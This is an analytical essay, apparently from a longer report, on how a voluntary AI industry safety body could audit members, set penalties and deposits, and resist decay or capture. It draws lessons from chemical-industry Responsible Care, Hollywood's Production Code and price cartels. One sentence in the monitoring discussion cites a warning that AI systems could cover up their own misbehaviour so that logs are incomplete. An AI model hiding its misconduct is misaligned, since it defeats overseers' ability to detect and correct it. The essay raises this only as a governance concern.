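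| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and examines the whole company | A search of logs and interviews with staff found no unreported incidents |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | The logs are complete enough to reveal a missing report |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | The company has not concealed an important incident |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the upper two levels as currently unachievable. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them, but their account of what each level can show seems sound.

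AAL-1 is too weak for a reporting rule, because the most likely breach is an incident that the company leaves out of its reports. At AAL-2, the auditor can look for such incidents. If a company has concealed three incidents in three different weeks, an auditor who thoroughly checks 13 of the year's 52 weeks, chosen at random, has about a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one. Any penalty depends on this probability of detection.

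An auditor with two sources can also estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose the logs reveal 12 incidents, interviews reveal 10, and six appear in both. The interviews revealed half of the incidents in the logs. If they also revealed half of all incidents, there were 20 in total. The two sources together revealed 16, so about four were missed. This method assumes that the sources are independent. An incident that managers deliberately hid is likely to be missing from both, which would make the true number higher.

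The rule also has to say when the 72 hours begin. If they begin when the company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring can miss many incidents and still comply. An auditor would therefore have to test the monitoring as well as the reports, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, so even an honest company's logs may be incomplete.

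The number of incidents could be large. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and OpenAI might classify many of the 80 as minor. If a rule left "serious" undefined, each developer could decide for itself which incidents qualified.

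### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good access doesn't help much if the auditor would rather not report a problem. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system:

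- Plants got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

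The experiment made most of these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The plants also had a reason to act on honest reports, because a state regulator could punish heavy polluters. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors bias their findings in favor of clients who can replace them, and that paying auditors differently can largely stop this.

AI developers currently choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers. But it still needs them to grant access for future assessments, which creates a weaker form of the conflict of interest that fees would create.

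Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. The article also describes the $1 billion mentioned earlier as the minimum *each* company expects to invest in AI safety over five years, not a fee to Accenture.

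California's AB 1405 focuses on auditors' conduct. Under its 2025 text, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. This would make it easier to identify auditors with bad records. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, and Gujarat's experience suggests that this matters more.

A safety body could copy much of the Gujarat experiment by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a common fund of members' fees. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work, and some of them would have conflicts of interest. Rechecking is more practical, since a second team can rerun tests on a stored copy of the model, though it can't repeat an interview under the original conditions. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to supervise the auditors, with the power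 to withdraw their accreditation.

### Inspection and trade secrets

Information that reveals a danger can also be valuable to a rival. For example, a training method that makes a model deceptive may also make it unusually capable. Reuters reports that developers fear evaluators could take such knowledge to competitors, and that this fear has led to disputes over access and redactions. It would be greater with INPO-style inspectors on loan from other developers.

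Independent inspectors with long cooling-off periods before they can join a rival would reduce the risk of leaking confidential information. They could read the most sensitive material on site and tell the safety body only whether the member had complied. Other members can learn that a rival reported an incident late without learning how it trained its model. Keeping such details from them would also reduce the antitrust risk.

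Redactions are harder to settle, because a company can use secrecy to hide both valuable techniques and embarrassing findings. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions helps, but readers still can't judge who is correct. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. A safety body would also benefit from an independent reviewer who could read the full text and overrule unjustified redactions. Neither Anthropic's published terms nor the agreements OpenAI has described give that power to anyone outside the company.

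## Penalties that make rules hold

Inspections deter a member from breaching the rules only if it expects to lose something if caught. Under the deterrence formula given at the start, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from the breach.

In the two-firm example, a firm that cut corners alone earned 13 or 40 instead of 10, a gain of 3 or 30. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the penalty must exceed 10 to deter a firm from cutting corners for the smaller gain, and 100 for the larger.

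A penalty also can't exceed the value of membership, known as the participation limit, because a member would resign rather than pay more. If membership is worth 40 and the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the expected penalty for a breach is at most 12. That is enough to deter the breach worth 3 but not the one worth 30, even if the rules set a fine of 1,000. To deter the larger breach, the body would have to raise the chance of detection above 75 per cent or make membership worth more than 100.

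The value of membership depends on how long a member expects to need it. If membership is worth 5 a year, it is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, to a firm that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's. It is worth only 12.5 to a firm that expects the race to end soon and values next year's profit at 60 per cent of this year's. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the threat of losing membership could deter the first firm from breaches worth up to 15, but the second only from breaches worth up to 3.75.

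### Responsible Care

After the Bhopal gas leak, the chemical industry tried for years to run a safety code, Responsible Care, with almost no penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, trace the code to the industry's declining reputation in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

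The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered:

- emergency planning and relations with neighbours;
- pollution prevention;
- process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks;
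- employees' health and safety;
- transport and distribution;
- product stewardship, meaning the safe use of chemicals after they leave the plant.

The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing" reductions in waste without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none.

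Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association gradually became stricter. At first, only a consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and began telling one of its committees which companies were behind. In June 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. The participation limit predicts this when membership is worth less to a company than the effort of improving.

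### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested whether the codes reduced pollution at 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used federal reports on 246 toxic chemicals and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

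Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same branch.

After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence of harm. But neither analysis found any benefit from membership.

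The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have claimed great progress. But only non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

### Which companies join

Two problems could explain these results. Companies with poor records may have joined to benefit from the other members' good reputations, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also have made less effort once membership protected them, which is another case of moral hazard.

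A credible threat of expulsion works against both. Suppose a programme's good name is worth 6 to any company and joining costs 2. Following the rules costs a clean company another 2 and a dirty one another 10. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the rules and gains 4. If the body expels 70 per cent of such companies before they benefit, the dirty company's expected gain is 0.3 × 6 − 2 = −0.2, so it stays away, while the clean company still gains 2.

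In 2003, Lenox and Nash studied which firms joined four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports that more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely explanation rather than a proven one, which is right, since four programmes can differ in many other ways.

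Chemical distributors, which store and deliver what the manufacturers make, ran a stricter programme. According to Nash, their association suspended several members that missed a reporting deadline in July 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it removed three companies that refused to let an outside firm review their policies. After it introduced on-site audits in 1998, it removed nine more for refusing them. A company that failed an audit had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second visit.

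The distributors accepted this because their suppliers were already inspecting them, and a single audit was less trouble than a separate one for every supplier. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled chemicals, and in a study of 16 manufacturers, a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. The main penalty was therefore the loss of a supplier, which a distributor could not avoid by resigning from its association. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

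### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

Later research tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. It predicted whether a plant belonged to Responsible Care partly from pressures on the same firm's *other* plants. For example, local politics in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. Any later change in Louisiana would be easier to attribute to the programme. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, and the paper includes statistical checks of this assumption.

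Members' plants reduced their pollution, relative to their size, no more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members'. Average air pollution across all the plants was falling by 6 per cent a year, so joining offset roughly a year's reduction.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define the accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated the effect in two ways:

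| Method | Accidents prevented per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Predict membership from pollution rules that affect the firm | 2.99, a fall of 69% |
| Match members with similar non-members | 0.66 |

The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution rules affects accidents only by making firms join. That could be wrong if, for instance, new equipment installed to cut pollution also makes a plant safer. Matching avoids this assumption but can't adjust for unobserved differences. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, though even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

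The difference between pollution and accidents probably comes from who suffers the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and stops production, so the company already wants to prevent one and benefits from the process safety code's advice even if nobody checks that it follows it. Emissions mostly harm other people, so following the pollution code meant spending money for the neighbours' benefit.

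If this explanation is right, an AI safety body could manage without penalties for some of its rules. Developers already want to stop thieves from copying their models, so they would probably adopt good security advice. They would have much less reason to follow a pacing rule, or to run an expensive test for dangers that would mostly affect strangers.

### The move to outside certification

Starting in 1994, the chemical association offered outside reviews of its members' management, and about half the members had undergone one by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had a management system but not whether it worked. For example, they would confirm that the company had a written plan for a chemical spill on the road without judging how good the plan was. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

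The industry later adopted stronger rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to Lenox's research that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. Since 2005, every participant has needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

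In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise". He thinks effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure from the government or campaigners. The pollution and accident studies above stop in 2001 or earlier, so they are evidence about a code without compulsory certification, not about Responsible Care as it is now.

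### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

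The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, while Apple had the lowest at 13. Scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
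| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company kept the promise that also served as advertising. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with 17.)

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. The scores are nearly two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study since.

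The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the rest. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the weaker performers. The Forum's entry conditions may have helped, but its members were also among the largest and most closely watched developers, and might have published as much without the Forum.

Vague promises are hard to score and to penalise. For instance, the companies agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to invent a test for whether a company had done so. A company facing a fine would argue for a different test. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

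### Penalties open to an AI body

An AI safety body could use several kinds of penalty, but nearly all of them depend on someone outside the body.

| Penalty | Who must cooperate | How a rich developer could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers, recruits and journalists | Dispute the finding, or rely on having the best product |
| Fine under a contract | A court or arbitrator | Pay it as a business expense, or resign before breaking the rule |
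| Forfeited deposit | An independent holder of the money | Treat the deposit as the price of a breach |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers, and a law or customers that require cover | Pay for accidents itself |
| Expulsion | The other members | Carry on outside |
| Refusal of cloud computing or chips | Suppliers, and probably a government | Use its own data centres and the chips it already has |
| Loss of government contracts | Government buyers | Do without the revenue |

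Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose, but it works only if outsiders can tell members apart. King and Lenox warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen", because every member can cite the same membership. A body that wanted to embarrass a careless developer would have to publish each member's results by name. The chemical distributors' association refused to do this even for the companies it expelled.

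Fines need a contract and a way to enforce it, such as the arbitration used in the Bangladesh Accord. A rich developer can afford to contest a fine for years. The amount also has to grow with the developer's revenue.

A deposit is the most useful of these for a private body because it directly raises the cost of leaving. In the earlier example, skipping a test gained a developer $100 million, the body caught half of all breaches, and resigning cost only $20 million. Suppose each member had also deposited $250 million with a bank, and a member that resigned could recover it only after a final inspection. Cheating and then leaving would cost a developer up to $270 million if the body caught it, or $135 million on average, which is more than the $100 million gained by skipping the test.

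The deposit would be fairly cheap for an honest member. If the money earned 4 per cent in the bank and could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the member would lose $15 million a year. But a deposit large enough to enforce a pacing rule would cost far more. If breaking the rule were worth $5 billion, the deposit would have to be about $10 billion and would cost each member about $600 million a year, so few developers would sign.

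Forfeited deposits should go to a recipient other than the remaining members, such as a fund for safety research. Otherwise each developer would profit from finding its rivals guilty.

Losing insurance matters only to a company that can't operate without it, such as one that runs a nuclear plant. Expulsion is also a weak penalty for a developer with a popular model, which might lose little more than a membership badge and the warnings that members share.

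Refusing to supply computing power may be the most severe penalty. Losing a cloud provider could interrupt a developer's business within a day. Refusing to sell chips works more slowly, because the developer's existing chips would keep running. A developer that planned to double its computing power in a year would end the year with half of what it had planned. Google is particularly hard to penalise this way because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

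The suppliers also have mixed motives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and build AI models, so cutting off a developer might weaken a competitor but also lose them a very large customer. Competition law makes it risky for them to jointly refuse to supply a developer unless a government requires or authorises it. Officials could instead exclude the developer from government contracts on their own authority, but they might hesitate if that developer made the best model for defence or intelligence work.

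A private body could therefore probably enforce rules on testing and incident reports by requiring deposits and publicly naming developers that break them. To enforce a pacing rule, where a breach may be worth billions, it would need control over something a developer can't replace, which would almost certainly require a government's help.

### Graduated penalties

A body also has to decide how severely to punish a first offence. Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water successfully for generations. They generally punished a first offence lightly and increased the penalty for serious or repeated offences. She argued that a small fine could be enough because it reminded the offender that others were watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't the only ones obeying the rules. Developers in an assurance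 game also need to be reassured that others are complying.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a similar argument about government regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommended a pyramid of penalties, in which a regulator starts with persuasion, moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Most cases should end near the bottom, but only because companies believe the regulator could revoke their licence.

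Light first penalties suit AI because the rules will be new and the tests unreliable. Suppose inspectors wrongly find a breach in 5 per cent of yearly inspections. A $1 billion penalty would then cost an honest member an expected $50 million a year, and it might reasonably resign. If the first penalty were $20 million, the expected cost would fall to $1 million a year.

A calculating member can exploit a light first penalty. Suppose a breach gains 3, the chance of detection is 30 per cent, and the fines are 5 for a first offence and 20 for a second. A member with a clean record faces an expected fine of only 1.5 per breach, so it breaks the rule until it is caught. By then it has broken the rule 3.3 times on average, gaining 10 and paying 5. It then complies, because the expected fine for another breach is 6. Mild penalties therefore work best when most members want to comply and most breaches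 are mistakes.

One remedy is to make closer inspection part of the first penalty. Thomas suggests that an AI body could require extra tests for a borderline model and stricter monitoring of a repeat offender, and leave large fines and the suspension of models already in use to the supervising agency. Closer inspection also helps with the participation limit because it lowers the penalty needed to deter a breach. If a breach is worth 30 to a member, raising the chance of detection from 30 to 80 per cent reduces the necessary penalty from 100 to 37.5. A member that values its membership at 40 would then pay the penalty rather than leave.

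Some breaches should bring a severe penalty without a warning first. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, so a warning would come too late. Hiding an incident deserves similar treatment, because every other penalty depends on detection and concealment makes detection less likely. The rules should list these cases in advance, since the other members may be reluctant to impose a severe penalty on a company they work with every week.

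A purely private body is weakest at the top of the pyramid, because of the participation limit. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may need to administer the penalties, and give the nuclear regulator that backs INPO as an example. The chemical association's pyramid had shame at the bottom and expulsion at the top, but the association expelled no members in its first decade.

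## Why some bodies last and others decay

A safety body is stable if its members stay, it keeps enforcing its rules, and the rules keep up with the hazard. This differs from the stability of a coalition, which depends only on who wants to join or leave. Keeping members is weak evidence that a safety body is working, because it can do so by asking little of them. The chemical association's membership grew during the decade in which it expelled nobody.

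Rapid progress in AI makes it hard for a safety body's rules to keep up, so the body can decay even if no member resigns or breaks a rule. Suppose a rule covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the rule wouldn't cover the new model.

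### How long cartels last

Economists have studied price cartels more closely than any other agreement among competitors. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten, and a few lasted for decades. Experience seems to help cartels last. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years.

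Levenstein and Suslow also compared case studies of 19 industries, which covered 50 separate cartels. These were the main causes of failure:

| Cause | Share of cartels it ended |
|---|---|
| Entry by outsiders | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| War | 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Cheating | Under 10% |

Studies of broader samples of international cartels attribute between 24 and 59 per cent of failures to "cheating and disagreement". But that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares, so the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Members of successful cartels also invested heavily in watching each other, so the low figure for cheating doesn't mean that cartels could do without inspection.

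Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), covered 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. About a third of them compensated members that sold less than their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though they may have retaliated because they were already in trouble.

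Members' impatience also matters. The same study found that members close to bankruptcy undermined cartels, but market interest rates had no clear effect. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a larger study of more than 500 American cartels, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. A developer that is running out of money may therefore be a less reliable member than a rich one, whatever its executives think about safety.

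The evidence from cartels is only a partial guide to AI safety bodies. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels, so how long the cartels lasted partly reflects how long the authorities took to catch them. A lawful safety body wouldn't have to hide, and could enforce its contracts in court. But it would raise its members' costs instead of their profits, and its rules would be easier to break in secret than a cartel's. Cheating would therefore probably end a larger share of safety bodies than of cartels.

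The end of a cartel can be hard to date. Members of one that sold organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, later disagreed about whether it had broken up around 1992 or had only been working badly. An AI safety body could end up in the same state, still meeting regularly but with rules that no longer affect what anyone does.

### The Hollywood Production Code

American film studios, facing a real threat of regulation, enforced a common code fairly strictly for about two decades, much longer than the average cartel lasts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that states could censor films, and New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio had censorship boards. The studios' trade association adopted its Production Code in 1930 to show that the industry could police itself. The code barred films that would lower their viewers' morals and required that sin and crime be punished in the end.

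At first the code had little effect. A studio that objected to a decision could appeal to a "jury" of studio executives. Koppes writes in *Show Stoppers* that the jury usually sided with the studio, since each juror knew he might need the others' votes next time. During the Depression, weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and studios made more daring films to bring audiences back. Each studio kept the extra ticket sales from its own films, but the public anger they caused hurt the whole industry.

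By 1934 reformers were calling for federal censorship, and a Catholic boycott in Philadelphia had cut takings at neighbourhood cinemas by 15 to 20 per cent. The association responded with three changes:

- A new office, the Production Code Administration, checked scripts and finished films and gave a seal to those it approved.
- A studio that released a film without a seal faced a $25,000 fine.
- Appeals went to the association's board in New York, whose members were more concerned with the industry as a whole. Few succeeded.

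The $25,000 fine was small for a major film. Howard Hughes claimed to have invested $2 million in his western *The Outlaw*, so the fine would have been little more than 1 per cent of his costs. The studios had a stronger penalty because they controlled distribution and owned the best cinemas. Their chains had about 20 per cent of American cinemas but took 50 to 80 per cent of the revenue. The rules also covered independent producers who used a member's distribution network, according to the text in *Juvenile Delinquency*, the record of a 1955 Senate hearing.

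This power to exclude films was limited. In 1946 Hughes's company asked a federal court to stop the association from withdrawing the seal from *The Outlaw* in a dispute over its advertisements. The company claimed that more than 90 per cent of cinemas refused films without a seal. Judge Bright (1946), in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, found no proof of this and noted that many such films were showing around the country. Hughes's distributor, United Artists, had left the association and was no longer bound by the association's rules. However, the judge accepted that members could reasonably agree not to distribute unapproved films.

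In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in the *Paramount* antitrust case, and over the following years they had to give up their cinema chains. The director Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953 and made good money from it. Studios later began releasing films without seals too. The association loosened the code in 1956 and, as *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* describes, weakened it considerably in 1966. It replaced the code with age ratings in 1968.

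| Period | Membership | Enforcement | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 to 1934 | Major studios stayed | Weak | Strict on paper |
| 1934 to early 1950s | Nearly all stayed | Strong | Strict |
| Mid-1950s to 1968 | Most stayed | Increasingly weak | Loosened twice |

Hollywood's production code held while the studios controlled distribution and failed after they lost that control. Other changes in the same years help explain why film-makers wanted to defy the code and why the public accepted their defiance. In 1952 the Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection, which made government censorship less of a threat. Television helped to halve weekly cinema attendance by the mid-1950s, and foreign films offered audiences franker material. The studios' loss of their cinemas explains how an unapproved film could make money, and the code would probably have lasted longer if they had kept them.

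The public had also become harder to shock, so some of the loosening was a sensible response to a smaller hazard. AI developers could not easily justify loosening on the same grounds while their models become more capable.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the studios' cinemas is the cloud computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell. A safety body that cut rule-breakers off from these services would have real power, but a court could take that power away, as the Supreme Court did in Hollywood.

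### Entry by new and open-weight developers

An AI safety body could decay in at least four ways: new competitors could enter, one member could gain a sudden lead, the threat of legislation could fade, or the largest members could take control. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of ruining the body in any year, the body has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting five years. Eliminating one of these dangers would raise that to just 21 per cent, so a body needs some defence against all of them.

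New competitors can destroy an agreement quickly. High prices for vitamin B6 attracted Chinese producers, who raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the following year. A safety rule doesn't raise prices in the same way, but it can slow members down and make it easier for outsiders to catch up with them. In July 2026 Kahn reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many had expected.

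A body can respond by regularly revising its membership threshold to cover newcomers. Thomas would also let the supervising agency designate individual companies that had plainly organised themselves to avoid the rules. But a new threshold affects only companies that a law or contract already reaches. A private American body, for example, could only invite Moonshot to join.

New members can also reopen old arguments about fees, votes and how strict the rules should be. Setting standard terms for newcomers in advance could reduce this problem, but founders may resist giving a later arrival an equal vote, especially if it is a company they hoped to stay ahead of.

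### A sudden technical lead

A member that makes a breakthrough has much more to gain by breaking the rules. Members can prepare for this with a trigger, an event that automatically brings stricter rules into force. For example, a developer might have to pause and admit more inspectors once its model can do most of the work of building its successor.

Members should agree on the trigger before anyone knows who will reach it. Suppose six developers are equally likely to take the lead, and triggering the rule would leave the leader 30 worse off and each of the other five 10 better off. Before anyone takes the lead, each developer expects to gain (5 × 10 − 30)/6, or about 3.3, so all six should accept the rule. Once one developer is ahead, it would lose 30 and vote against the rule.

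Developers know more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. A developer that expected to reach the trigger soon might oppose it or argue for a vague definition. The developer would also control much of the evidence about whether it had reached the trigger, so this defence depends on inspectors with access to internal models.

The leader could also resign. A notice period makes resigning less attractive because the rules and penalties apply until it ends. Suppose freedom from the rules is worth 5 units a month to the leader and its lead will last eight months. If it can leave at once, it gains 40 units. With three months' notice it gains 25, and with twelve months' notice it gains nothing because its lead ends before the notice period does.

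A long notice period would discourage some developers from joining. A cautious member might also give notice every year and withdraw it if no breakthrough came. The body could forbid this or charge for it. The body would still need a court to act quickly against a member that ignored its notice period, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than eight months.

Members could also adopt the kind of compensation scheme that stabilised cartels, paying a developer for sales it lost because of the trigger. This would make the rule easier to accept, but payments between competitors for lost sales look very much like a cartel, so this may be the defence that competition law is least likely to allow.

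### A fading legislative threat

Members may accept strict rules because they fear a law, then lose interest when that fear fades. Suppose a law would cost a developer 10 and initially has a 40 per cent chance of passing. If self-regulation would reduce that chance to zero, the developer would pay up to 4 for it. If the chance of a law halves every two years as people forget the last accident, the developer would pay only 2 after two years and 1 after four. After about ten months, it would no longer support a rule that cost it 3.

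The memory of a disaster doesn't always fade quickly. Barnett and King found no sign that investors forgot Bhopal during the 1990s. But an election or a court decision can suddenly change the threat of government action, as the 1952 ruling that gave films free-speech protection did. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, has outlasted many changes of government, but a federal agency with the power to close a plant has backed it throughout.

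Congress could preserve the threat of regulation by writing basic rules into law now and suspending them for as long as an agency certified each year that the private body was doing its job. If the agency refused or failed to certify the body, the rules would take effect automatically. A lax body would then no longer escape regulation because officials were too busy or divided to act.

A fallback could also help keep the rules up to date as the hazard changes. Thomas expects that a private body under no pressure would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute and never revising them. The annual certificate could depend on whether the body had reviewed its tests and thresholds.

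The weakness is that Congress would have to pass the fallback while the threat was still strong, and a later Congress could repeal it. The agency might also certify the body without examining it properly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the most obvious candidate for the job, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months in the post. An agency with that much turnover would struggle to judge whether a private body's tests were out of date.

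### Capture by the largest members

A regulator is captured when the firms it regulates control its decisions. Capture is harder to notice than a member's resignation, because the favoured members have good reason to stay. Large developers would probably pay most of an AI body's costs and employ many of the people who understood its tests. They could also weaken the body badly by leaving, so its staff would be reluctant to offend them.

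The usual defence against industry control is a majority of independent directors. Thomas would also give board members staggered terms of more than four years, so that nobody could replace the whole board at once. But the narrow majority he proposes can often fail. If a board has seven independent and five industry directors, and the industry directors vote together, they need two independent votes to win. If each independent director has a 20 per cent chance of siding with them, they will win 42 per cent of the time. With nine independent and three industry directors, they would win only 9 per cent of the time.

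Developers may refuse to join a body whose board they can rarely influence. A larger majority of independent directors doesn't help if those directors get all their information from the companies. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, even though public members hold a majority on its board. Independent directors would need their own technical staff and the right to commission tests.

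As another safeguard, an AI body should keep its members' employees off the panels that hear appeals, even if those employees help write the rules. Hollywood's appeals jury was lenient because the executives on it might later bring appeals of their own.

### Whether a temporary body has failed

A body that disappears after five years may still have succeeded if a good law replaces it. The voluntary council that became NERC gave the electricity industry written standards and experienced staff, which Congress could build on when it made the rules compulsory. An AI body could similarly leave a regulator with tested methods, trained inspectors and a record of past incidents.

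A temporary body can also do harm by delaying legislation. Suppose a law would arrive in three years and cut the yearly risk of a disaster by 60 per cent, and a voluntary body would cut it by 20 per cent until then. The public would gain three years of partial protection, but each year that the body delayed the law would leave the public with a 20 per cent cut instead of 60. A delay of more than 18 months would therefore outweigh the benefit.

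A collective body can also lead to laws that outlast it. Levenstein and Suslow mention that some historians trace the Interstate Commerce Commission, America's first federal railway regulator, to the railways' repeated failure to keep their cartels together. On that account, the law gave the railways a stability they couldn't achieve by themselves. Thomas thinks developers that joined a temporary AI body would help set norms likely to be carried into law. That gives them a good reason to join, but rules that suit the first members could also become permanent obligations for everyone else.

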